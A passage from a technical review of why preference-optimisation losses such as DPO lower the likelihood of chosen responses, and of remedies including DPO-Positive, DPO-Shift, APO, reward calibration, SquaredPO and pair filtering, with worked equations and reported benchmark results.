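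Under DPO, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses ended at about −25. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.48 to 86.89. ACPO, the paper's own method, weakens the push on the rejected response once the margin reaches a target that depends on response length. With ACPO, the chosen reward stayed near +10, the rejected reward ended near −20, and the POPE score rose to 89.22.

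Huang and colleagues describe the DPO result as likelihood displacement, but it doesn't meet the definition that Razin and colleagues use, which compares the end of training with the start. The chosen responses finished with a reward of +2. Since Huang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability of those responses was about 20 higher than under the reference model. The responses had become less likely than at their peak, but they were still more likely than before training.

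The chosen reward is also less closely linked to hallucination than it seems. IPO hardly moved the chosen reward, yet the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.71 with IPO, well above its score with DPO. If a high chosen reward protected the model, DPO should have done better than IPO. DPO also improved some other scores, such as reading English text in images (from 0.456 to 0.479). The experiments show that ACPO beat DPO on these models and that DPO made this kind of hallucination worse, but they don't show that the late decline in the chosen reward was the cause.

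The rise followed by a decline occurs with text as well as images. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found it in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small text model, where the probability of preferred responses rose slowly before falling, while that of dispreferred responses fell throughout.

### The argument that likelihoods should fall

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the fall is what one should expect. (Rafailov also led the work that introduced DPO.) Their argument uses the average implicit reward over responses that the reference model itself would write:

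$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The original identity is for single tokens, but it also holds for whole responses. Once training changes the model, the KL divergence is positive, so the average on the left side of the identity must be negative.

Developers commonly run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses before DPO, so that the reference model's own responses resemble them. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that in this case the average implicit reward of the chosen responses must fall along with that of the reference model's responses.

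In an experiment with Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew when SFT came before DPO. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen summaries' implicit reward stayed above zero.

The identity is correct, but it proves less than the conclusion needs. Suppose the reference model answers "No" with probability 0.85 and something else with probability 0.15. If training raises "No" to 0.95, the average log-ratio is

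$$0.85\log\frac{0.95}{0.85}+0.15\log\frac{0.05}{0.15}\approx-0.07$$

The average has fallen even though the preferred answer has become more likely. If "No" falls to 0.01, the average is about −3.5. Both changes satisfy the identity, so we can't tell from a negative average whether a change was good or disastrous.

The step from the reference model's responses to the chosen ones also needs a strong assumption. Let $p_c$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Their average implicit reward is then

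$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_c}\big[\hat r(y)\big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_c\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_c\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The average is negative only if the trained model is further from the chosen responses than the reference model was. If SFT had reproduced their distribution perfectly, the first term would be zero and any change to the model would lower the average. Ordinary SFT is imperfect, so the chosen responses can still become more likely. Without SFT they have more room to do so, which fits the experiment.

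The experiment's results also fit other explanations, such as the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland say causes steeper falls after longer SFT. SFT can't be the only cause, since the fall also occurs without it.

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the average can fall without the chosen responses becoming less likely. They warn that when the chosen responses do become less likely, DPO is lowering the likelihood of all the training data in favour of "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting. Nobody has rated those responses, and the identity doesn't show whether they are good. It also sets no limit on how far the likelihood of the chosen responses should fall.

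### Likelihood that is too high

A more direct test is whether models perform better when they keep their chosen responses likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set value. They tried six settings of the main parameter for each method. During training they tracked the average log-probability per token of chosen responses in held-out pairs. They also used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

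The models did best when the likelihood of the chosen responses was in the middle of the range. Combining the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood did not give the best results, and very wide margins between the two often came with worse results, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. For both model sizes, a curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

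Shi and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Models with a lower chosen likelihood wrote more varied responses, which seems to help on open-ended prompts up to a point. But on two sets of general-knowledge questions, which test factual recall, scores rose with the likelihood of the chosen responses. So the best likelihood depends on the task, and it makes sense that Pang and colleagues saw serious harm in mathematics, where variety helps little if the answer is wrong.

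These are correlations across runs that also differed in their losses and settings. A model with a middling likelihood might do well because it trained for a sensible length of time, not because of the likelihood itself. Still, the results are evidence against treating a high likelihood for chosen responses as a goal in itself. *AIPO* (2024) likewise reports a DPO variant whose performance improved while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, although it still adds an SFT term to guard against rapid changes in the model.

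### Learning from two weak answers

If the chosen response is worse than what the model already writes, there is little reason to make it more likely. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that pairs with such a chosen response can still be useful. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when imitating the better one would make the model worse.

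Their simplest experiment defines quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average before training.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate responses with three headings brought its number of headings down towards three. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number far above anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The comparison gives the model a direction to move in but no point at which to stop. This is useful when more is better, but people don't want responses with 81 headings.

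The same approach worked for general quality, with much smaller effects. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which raised its average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu's original preference data, which relied on far stronger models and on GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0.

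They explain why this can work with a simple classifier. Represent the ideal classifier by a vector $\theta^*$ and measure any other classifier's quality by the cosine between its vector and $\theta^*$. The student starts at $\alpha_0$, and two teachers with cosines $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$ supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training moves the student roughly along the difference between the teachers' vectors (scaled to length one), and this improves it at first if

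$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,e$$

Here $e$ measures how much the errors in that difference align with the student's own. The teachers' quality enters only through $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the student improves as long as $e$ is below 0.09. In high dimensions, unrelated errors barely overlap, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. Training still has to stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

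These results show that a model can improve without imitating its chosen responses. This removes the main reason to insist that weak chosen responses become more likely, though it doesn't show that chosen responses should become less likely.

The reverse case did cause harm. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, and only two of them made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. Both used a 72-billion-parameter model for the chosen responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model for the rejected ones. The log-likelihoods of both responses fell in these runs, and Geng and colleagues suggest that training was lowering the probability of responses much better than the model's own. The fall may not be the only cause of the harm, because the paired responses were also close in quality, which may have weakened the training signal. But the pattern agrees with the exact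 solution of the RLHF problem, in which a response much better than the reference model's usual output should gain probability.

### What to log besides the margin

The margin grows in nearly all of these experiments, whether the model improves or not, so a practitioner needs other measurements. The easiest to obtain are the separate implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, which DPO already computes. Recording them throughout training is useful because a rise followed by a decline can look like a modest gain if one compares only the first and last values. Keeping the values for individual responses also helps, since a group of them can keep falling even when the average does not.

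*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC at different levels of KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model is from the reference model. The models tested had 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs based on the ten most likely tokens at each position. One is their entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Suppose only two tokens matter and the chosen response's token starts at a probability of 0.9. As it falls to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit, and as it falls to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47. A fall in entropy after a rise therefore suggests that other tokens have become more likely than those of the chosen response. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy often began to fall at the same point as the win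 probability.

The other sign is the total probability of the ten tokens. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy kept rising while this total shrank, so the model picked unlikely tokens more often and its responses got worse. Neither sign measures whether the tokens that gain probability are good ones, and some tasks need a broad distribution.

A model can get worse at something else even when all of these numbers look good. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a loss that combined a per-token version of DPO with an SFT term on the chosen responses. The likelihood of the chosen responses barely changed. Over 96% of the margin came from the rejected responses, whose probability per token fell by a factor of about a million.

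Yet accuracy fell by 30 points, averaged over eight runs, on a task where the model had to assign a query one of five labels. It fell by 3.5 points on writing tool calls and by only 0.6 on extracting details from a passage. The correct labels also became less likely, by a factor of about four per token. The cause is uncertain, partly because Yuan didn't run the same training without the SFT term. Accuracy may have fallen most on labelling because the preference data was mostly long prose answers and included no labelling examples, but it included no extraction examples either.

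A log should therefore include accuracy on tasks outside the preference data, and the log-probability of their correct answers, at several points in training. Scoring rules and numerical precision can also change the results. Partway through Yuan's runs, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact string matching, but 98.8% once the scorer accepted "1" in place of "Item 1". The final margin was about 7 in the compressed 4-bit form used for training and about 3 at 16 bits.

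For safety training, the most informative record is the model's responses. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the loss fell despite the failure, but sampling responses to a fixed set of unsafe prompts at each checkpoint and counting the refusals would have revealed it.

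## Remedies for preference losses and what they cost

Many remedies for likelihood displacement look different on paper but change the same two numbers. As Chen and colleagues show, any loss that depends only on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses moves the model's weights in the direction

$$d_c\,g_c-d_r\,g_r$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which depend on the model and the data. The loss determines only how strongly training pushes the chosen response up ($d_c$) and the rejected one down ($d_r$), and in DPO $d_c$ and $d_r$ are always equal.

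### The disentanglement band

Because of gradient entanglement, each push also moves the other response. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$d_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2-d_r\,(g_c\cdot g_r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_c\,(g_c\cdot g_r)-d_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2$$

Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the gradients, and suppose it is positive. Let $k=\lVert g_r\rVert/\lVert g_c\rVert$ be the ratio of their lengths. Dividing the first expression by $d_r\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ shows that the chosen response does not fall if $d_c/d_r$ is at least $\rho k$. Dividing the second by $d_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ shows that the rejected response does not rise if $d_c/d_r$ is at most $k/\rho$. Both hold when

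$$\rho k\;\le\;\frac{d_c}{d_r}\;\le\;\frac{k}{\rho}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Below it both responses fall, and above it both rise.

In the earlier example, the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, so the band runs from 1.2 to 3.33. The table shows the changes for three values of $d_c$, with $d_r=1$.

| $d_c/d_r$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
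|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

The band narrows as the gradients align. Its upper edge is 2.8 times its lower edge at a cosine of 0.6, but only 1.1 times at 0.95. The band describes a single small step on a single pair, and both the cosine and the gradients' lengths change during training. It is more useful for explaining which way the responses move than for predicting how far.

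### Anchoring the chosen response or the pair

The simplest anchor is an SFT term on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

This adds $\lambda$ to $d_c$, so the ratio of the pushes becomes $1+\lambda/(\beta(1-a))$, where $a$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the observed preference. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the ratio starts at 2, inside the band of the example. DPO's push fades as the margin grows but the SFT push does not, so the ratio reaches 5.2 when $a$ is 0.88, and both responses would rise. Chen and colleagues saw both responses rise in Pythia-2.8B with CPO, which combines an SFT term with a version of the DPO loss that has no reference model.

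In the mathematics experiment by Pang and colleagues, DPO with an added SFT term scored 11 points higher than DPO alone. The term makes sense there because the chosen solutions were correct. If the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes, the term still trains the model to imitate them.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

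$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)-\beta\lambda\max\Big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\Big)\Big)$$

This loss is ordinary DPO while the chosen response is above its reference probability. Below that, the derivative with respect to the chosen log-probability is $1+\lambda$ times the size of the derivative with respect to the rejected one, so $d_c/d_r=1+\lambda$. In the example, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 would stop the chosen response's probability from falling, and any $\lambda$ above 2.33 would also raise the rejected response's probability until the chosen response returned to its reference probability. Because the penalty only pushes the chosen response back up to its starting probability, it encourages imitation of that response less strongly than the SFT term does.

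Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, anchor the pair as a whole. Let $\bar\pi(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which keeps long and short responses on a similar scale. Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)^2$$

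If the two means start at 0.40 and 0.35, moving them to 0.45 and 0.30 adds no penalty, because their total stays at 0.75. Letting them fall to 0.30 and 0.20 adds a penalty of $0.16\lambda$. The penalty is meant to make the model learn the preference by moving probability within the pair, without changing the probabilities of other responses.

Chosen responses kept roughly the same likelihood during N-DPO training on UltraFeedback. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of over 9% on general benchmarks and over 20% on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended prompts. N-DPO also divides the log-probabilities in the DPO loss by response length, which may explain part of the difference from ordinary DPO. Another drawback is that a fixed total prevents the two responses from both becoming more likely, even when both are much better than the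 model's usual answers and the exact solution of the RLHF problem would raise both.

### Rebalancing the two pushes

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below one:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-f\,\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

The ratio of the pushes is then $1/f$. The loss also now changes when both responses' log-probabilities shift by the same amount. The three end states from the first section all had a DPO loss of 0.513. With $f=0.95$, the loss is 0.517 when the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, 0.542 when both fall, and 0.501 when both rise. So the factor penalises a joint fall, but it gives a joint rise a lower loss than the outcome people usually want, where only the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls.

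Yang and colleagues prove that the change has a price. Compared with a DPO step, a step with factor $f$ raises the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(g_c\cdot g_r)$. It changes the margin by an amount proportional to

$$(1-f)\big(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

The effect on the margin is negative whenever the dot product is smaller than the squared length of the rejected gradient. On the UltraFeedback test set, with an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, the dot product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the effect on the margin was negative for 81.7%. So for most pairs the factor makes the chosen response more likely but reduces the margin, and for over a quarter it makes the chosen response less likely.

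The recommended values of $f$ are close to one. These would be too close to one in the example with the band from 1.2 to 3.33, where $f$ would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.83. On real data, however, even small changes of $f$ away from one had visible effects. With $f=0.99$, the distribution of chosen log-probabilities shifted upwards, while the share of pairs with a positive margin hardly changed. With $f=1.05$, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

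The evidence on quality is mixed. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO and 6.74 with $f=0.9$, but 6.44 with $f=0.95$. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including schedules that changed $f$ during training. Seven beat DPO for Llama, but only three did for Qwen2-7B. With so many settings, some would probably beat DPO by chance. The perplexity of held-out chosen responses (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) differed far more, at 4.5 with $f=0.95$ and 19.0 with DPO. But the method aims for low perplexity on chosen responses, so this isn't separate evidence that the model writes better answers.

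Chen and colleagues propose *reward calibration*, which adjusts the ratio during training. It aims for $d_c/d_r=k$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, where the ratio can drift furthest in either direction before leaving the band. If the current ratio is $r$, the method multiplies $d_c$ by $\sqrt{k/r}$ and divides $d_r$ by the same number. This changes the loss's gradients but not its value.

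In the example, DPO's weights of 1 and 1 become 1.41 and 0.71. The chosen log-probability now rises by 0.57 and the rejected log-probability falls by 1.13, so the margin grows by 1.70 instead of 2.6. At the middle of the band, both changes are proportional to $1-\rho$. The model therefore learns very little from the pair if the gradients are almost parallel, and no choice of weights can separate the two responses quickly without large pushes.

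Measuring full gradient lengths would take a lot of compute, so the method measures them only in the output layer or the last trainable layers, and it smooths the estimates over training steps. Training Mistral-7B with the method took about 11.4 hours instead of 11. Training Pythia-410M, with all weights trainable, took 59 minutes instead of 50.

The headline result is for Mistral-7B, whose average score on six benchmarks was 24.3 after DPO and 36.4 with calibration. But the DPO run had plainly failed. Its scores were close to what guessing would give on both MMLU-Pro (11.7%, with mostly ten options per question) and ARC (22.7%, with mostly four). Yet it scored 37.6% on school mathematics, almost the same as with calibration, which is odd for a broken model. SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference model, reached 36.4 without calibration. Calibration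 changed little when the original run was sound. Adding it to DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 44.8 to 45.3.

The results are stronger for open-ended answers, where Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO won 70.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against the uncalibrated baseline. Reward calibration therefore seems most useful as protection against a bad DPO run.

### Choosing a direction for the chosen response

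All these methods try to keep the chosen response from falling, which is a mistake if it is worse than the model's own answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* therefore offers two losses and leaves the choice to the developer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)\big)+\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{down}}=\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)\big)-\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

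APO-zero is for chosen responses that are better than the model's own. It pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and each push weakens as that response's implicit reward moves away from zero. APO-down is for chosen responses that are worse. It lowers both responses, the rejected one more. (At the very start its two effects on the chosen response cancel, and the downward push appears once the margin opens.)

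The paper tests this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. It evaluates the resulting models on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score over 18 epochs for the June and August 2024 versions of the benchmark.

| Source of the chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
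| Other models, about 80% of them weaker | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| The better of the model's own two answers | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revisions of the model's answers | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answers | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

The first and third rows fit the theory well. APO-down did best with weak chosen responses, and APO-zero did best with GPT-4-turbo's revisions. The second row fits less well. APO-zero produced the best single checkpoint on both versions, which the paper counts as a success, but APO-down did better on average. In the last row, the chosen responses came from a much stronger model, yet most of the averages are negative, while SFT on the same responses raised the score by 0.5 and 2.7 points. Choosing the right direction is therefore not enough if the two responses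 differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

In practice, someone has to find out whether the chosen responses are better than the model's, and the answer can differ between pairs in one dataset. The paper suggests using a reward model to choose the loss for each pair, which would require scores comparable across sources of text.

### Scoring the two responses separately

Another option is to drop the subtraction and judge each response against a fixed standard. KTO does this for single labelled responses. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* gives a version for pairs:

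$$\mathcal L=-\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big)-\sigma\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

This loss uses the KL divergence between the current model and the reference as its standard. The divergence is zero at the start, when the loss equals APO-zero apart from a constant. Later it is positive, so the chosen response has to gain probability to exceed it. As one would expect, this version did harm when the chosen responses came mostly from weaker models, lowering the average June score by 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 for DPO.

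Other losses in this group come from the statistics of density ratios, where the density ratio is a response's current probability divided by its reference probability. One that Chen and colleagues tested, DIL-BCE, treats the logarithm of this ratio, $\ell$, as the evidence in a yes-or-no classification of chosen and rejected responses:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(\ell_c)-\log\sigma(-\ell_r)$$

If the chosen log-probability falls by 10, this loss rises by about 9.3, however far the rejected log-probability has fallen. The upward push on the chosen response gets stronger as its probability falls, whereas in APO-zero it gets weaker. The downward push on the rejected response fades once that response is unlikely.

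The next table compares the ratio $d_c/d_r$ for several losses at the start of training and after the chosen log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected one by 30. For losses that use $\beta$, we set $\beta=0.1$.

| Loss | At the start | After both have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with an SFT term ($\lambda=0.05$) | 2 | 5.2 |
| DPO-Positive ($\lambda=2$) | 1 | 3 |
| DPO-Shift ($f=0.8$) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
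| APO-zero | 1 | 4.4 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.9 |
| DIL-BCE | 1 | about $10^{13}$ |

DPO-Positive, APO-zero and DIL-BCE all start with a ratio of 1, so their first step moves the weights in the same direction as DPO's. If that step lowers the chosen response's probability under DPO, it also does so under them. Unlike DPO's, their ratio rises as the responses become less likely, which can raise the chosen response's probability again. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' observation that training may reach the desired pattern only after an early stage.

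Separate scores don't guarantee good results. On Mistral-7B, DIL-BCE averaged 36.4, about the same as SimPO. But DDRO, another density-ratio loss, averaged 16.5 and scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks until reward calibration raised its average to 36.3. On Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE scored a point below DPO.

Guo and colleagues compared KTO with DPO after training a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. KTO scored higher on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions (25.7 against 19.2), and lower on the science questions in ARC (55.4 against 61.8). Neither was clearly better overall.

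### Repairing the regulariser

PRO, the method that Guo and colleagues built on their split of the DPO loss, keeps the comparison but adds the options that DPO leaves out. The split is easy to check for one pair. Let $t=\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)$. Since $-\log\sigma(-t)=-\log\sigma(t)+t$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(t)=-\frac t2+T(t),\qquad T(t)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(t)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-t)$$

The term $-t/2$ carries the preference label and pushes the two responses apart with constant strength. The regulariser $T(t)$ stays the same if the responses swap places, and it is lowest at $t=0$. Averaged over all pairs of responses, the first part becomes

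$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_y\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $s(y)$ is the response's chance of beating a random rival, minus one half. This form also accepts single ratings in place of comparisons.

The group of all unlabelled responses, which Guo and colleagues call the *hyper response* $H$, enters through the regulariser. For preference pairs, the PRO loss amounts, up to scaling, to the DPO loss plus two declared ties:

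$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)\big)+\kappa\Big[T\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(H)\big)+T\big(\hat r(y_r)-\hat r(H)\big)\Big]$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly the ties count. If an ordinary pair of responses has log-probabilities of −20 and −22, everything else has all but a few billionths of the probability, so $\hat r(H)$ is practically zero and the two ties pull each implicit reward towards zero. With $\kappa=1$, the loss is lowest at implicit rewards of about +0.76 and −0.76. With $\beta=0.1$, this makes the chosen response about 2,000 times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one about 2,000 times less likely. The loss is therefore lowest at a finite margin, whereas the DPO loss can always improve by widening the margin.

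This calculation assumes that training can set each probability freely. In a real network, the shared weights could still lower the chosen response's probability during training. However, Guo and colleagues report that the preferred responses became more likely with every type of feedback they tried. In the comparison with KTO and DPO, PRO for pairs scored 29.0 on IFEval and 61.3 on ARC, so it had most of the advantages of both. Each method used its best value of $\beta$ for each benchmark, which inflates all the scores.

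Using a regulariser means having to tune its strength. When Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the desirable responses from Anthropic-HH, a version of PRO for single labels won only 5.6% of comparisons at the original strength, and the model repeated meaningless tokens. Increasing the strength sevenfold raised the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% the method had reached with all the data.

Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty in the RLHF problem. KL is one of a family of measures, the *f-divergences*:

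$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

The derivation of DPO still works for suitable functions $f$, with $\beta f'(u)$ replacing the implicit reward. Here $u$ is the response's current probability divided by its reference probability. Setting $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the KL divergence.

The loss is exactly the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. This restricted problem has an unwelcome solution. Suppose that $f$ has its single lowest point at $u=c$, with $c$ no greater than one, and that for each response in the data, some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. Then at any optimum, every response in the data has at most $c$ times its reference probability.

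Suppose a chosen or rejected response had more probability than the amount that minimizes its penalty. Moving the excess to the equally good response outside the data would lower the penalty without lowering the average reward, so the original solution wasn't optimal. For KL, $u\log u$ is lowest at $u=1/e$, where $u$ is the ratio of a response's final probability to its reference probability. Both the chosen and the rejected response therefore end at no more than 37% of their reference probability. The fall can be much larger. If the best response outside the data has a reward 1 higher than the chosen response, and $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response ends at $e^{-11}$, or about one 60,000th, of its reference probability.

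The assumption about rewards is reasonable because the data has only two responses per prompt. But the same loss follows from the original problem, where the penalty covers everything and a good chosen response gains probability. The lemma therefore shows that the chosen response's probability can fall in an optimal solution to one of the problems that yield the loss, but it doesn't predict what a particular training run will do.

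To avoid this solution, Pipano and colleagues choose $f(u)=\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, which is lowest at $u=1$. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces $\beta\log u$ with

$$\beta\,\frac{\log u}{u}$$

A tenfold fall in the chosen response's probability now lowers the margin by $23\beta$ instead of $2.3\beta$. But the same expression peaks at $u=e$, so making a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as before doesn't improve the loss further. A tenfold fall in the rejected response's probability also adds $23\beta$ to the margin. Most of the possible improvement therefore still comes from lowering that probability, but unlike in DPO, a moderate fall is enough.

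In the TL;DR experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, though much less than under DPO. Of the summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.2% kept losing probability in each of the next three, compared with 99.6% under DPO. The model's win rate against its original version was 50.8% after one epoch and 51.0% after four, whereas DPO's dropped to 34.7%. SquaredPO prevented damage but barely improved the model. It was run with the usual DPO settings, including a very small $\beta$ of 0.01, so tuning might help.

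### Filtering or rewriting the pairs

If certain pairs cause the fall, one can leave them out and keep the ordinary DPO loss. Razin and colleagues tried this in the refusal experiment, where DPO had made models comply with more unsafe requests. They ranked the training pairs by a length-adjusted version of CHES, their measure of similarity between hidden states, and trained only on the 5% with the lowest scores.

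Filtering the dataset and adding an SFT term on the full dataset both prevented the loss of refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. This makes sense because filtering removes the harmful comparisons, whereas the SFT term keeps them and counteracts their effect. The SFT term would also train the model to repeat chosen responses that were themselves harmful.

The main drawback is having to discard 95% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. The pairs with high similarity scores tended to be two refusals or two harmful answers, so in this case a much simpler rule, keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, might have worked about as well. General helpfulness has no equivalent labels, so a similarity score would be more useful there.

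*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* follows almost the opposite principle. It used GPT-4-turbo to make small improvements to the model's own answer, so that the two responses would differ mainly in quality. The responses shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer. Such similar pairs might be risky by the reasoning behind CHES, but they gave the best results in that paper when trained with APO-zero, and only then. Small revisions plausibly give a cleaner signal about quality and also make an anchored loss more important, though none of these studies measured the CHES scores of revised pairs.

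### Changing the optimiser or the weight on tokens

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, leave both the data and the loss alone. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a small distance $\varrho$ in the direction that increases the loss most:

$$\epsilon=\varrho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\rVert}$$

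It then computes the gradient at $\theta+\epsilon$ and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The result depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes along a given direction.

Luo and colleagues study the same simplified classifier that Ren and Sutherland used for the squeezing effect. When ordinary training pushes an option down, the prediction error along a direction with curvature $h$ grows at a rate proportional to $h$. With SAM applied to the downward push, the rate is proportional to

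$$h-\tilde\varrho\,h^2$$

where $\tilde\varrho$ is a rescaled version of the distance. With $\tilde\varrho=0.5$, a direction with curvature 0.4 slows by 20% and one with curvature 0.05 by only 2.5%. SAM therefore mostly damps the directions in which errors grow fastest. For the upward push on the chosen response, it has the opposite effect and speeds up learning.

Luo and colleagues tracked GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a dataset of answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. With SAM, chosen responses became more likely, rejected responses lost probability more slowly, and the model's most confident response stopped gaining probability. They also report consistent gains on benchmarks for Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation needed for training because it computes every gradient twice. Luo and colleagues avoid this by changing only the output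 layer's weights in the first step, which adds almost no time.

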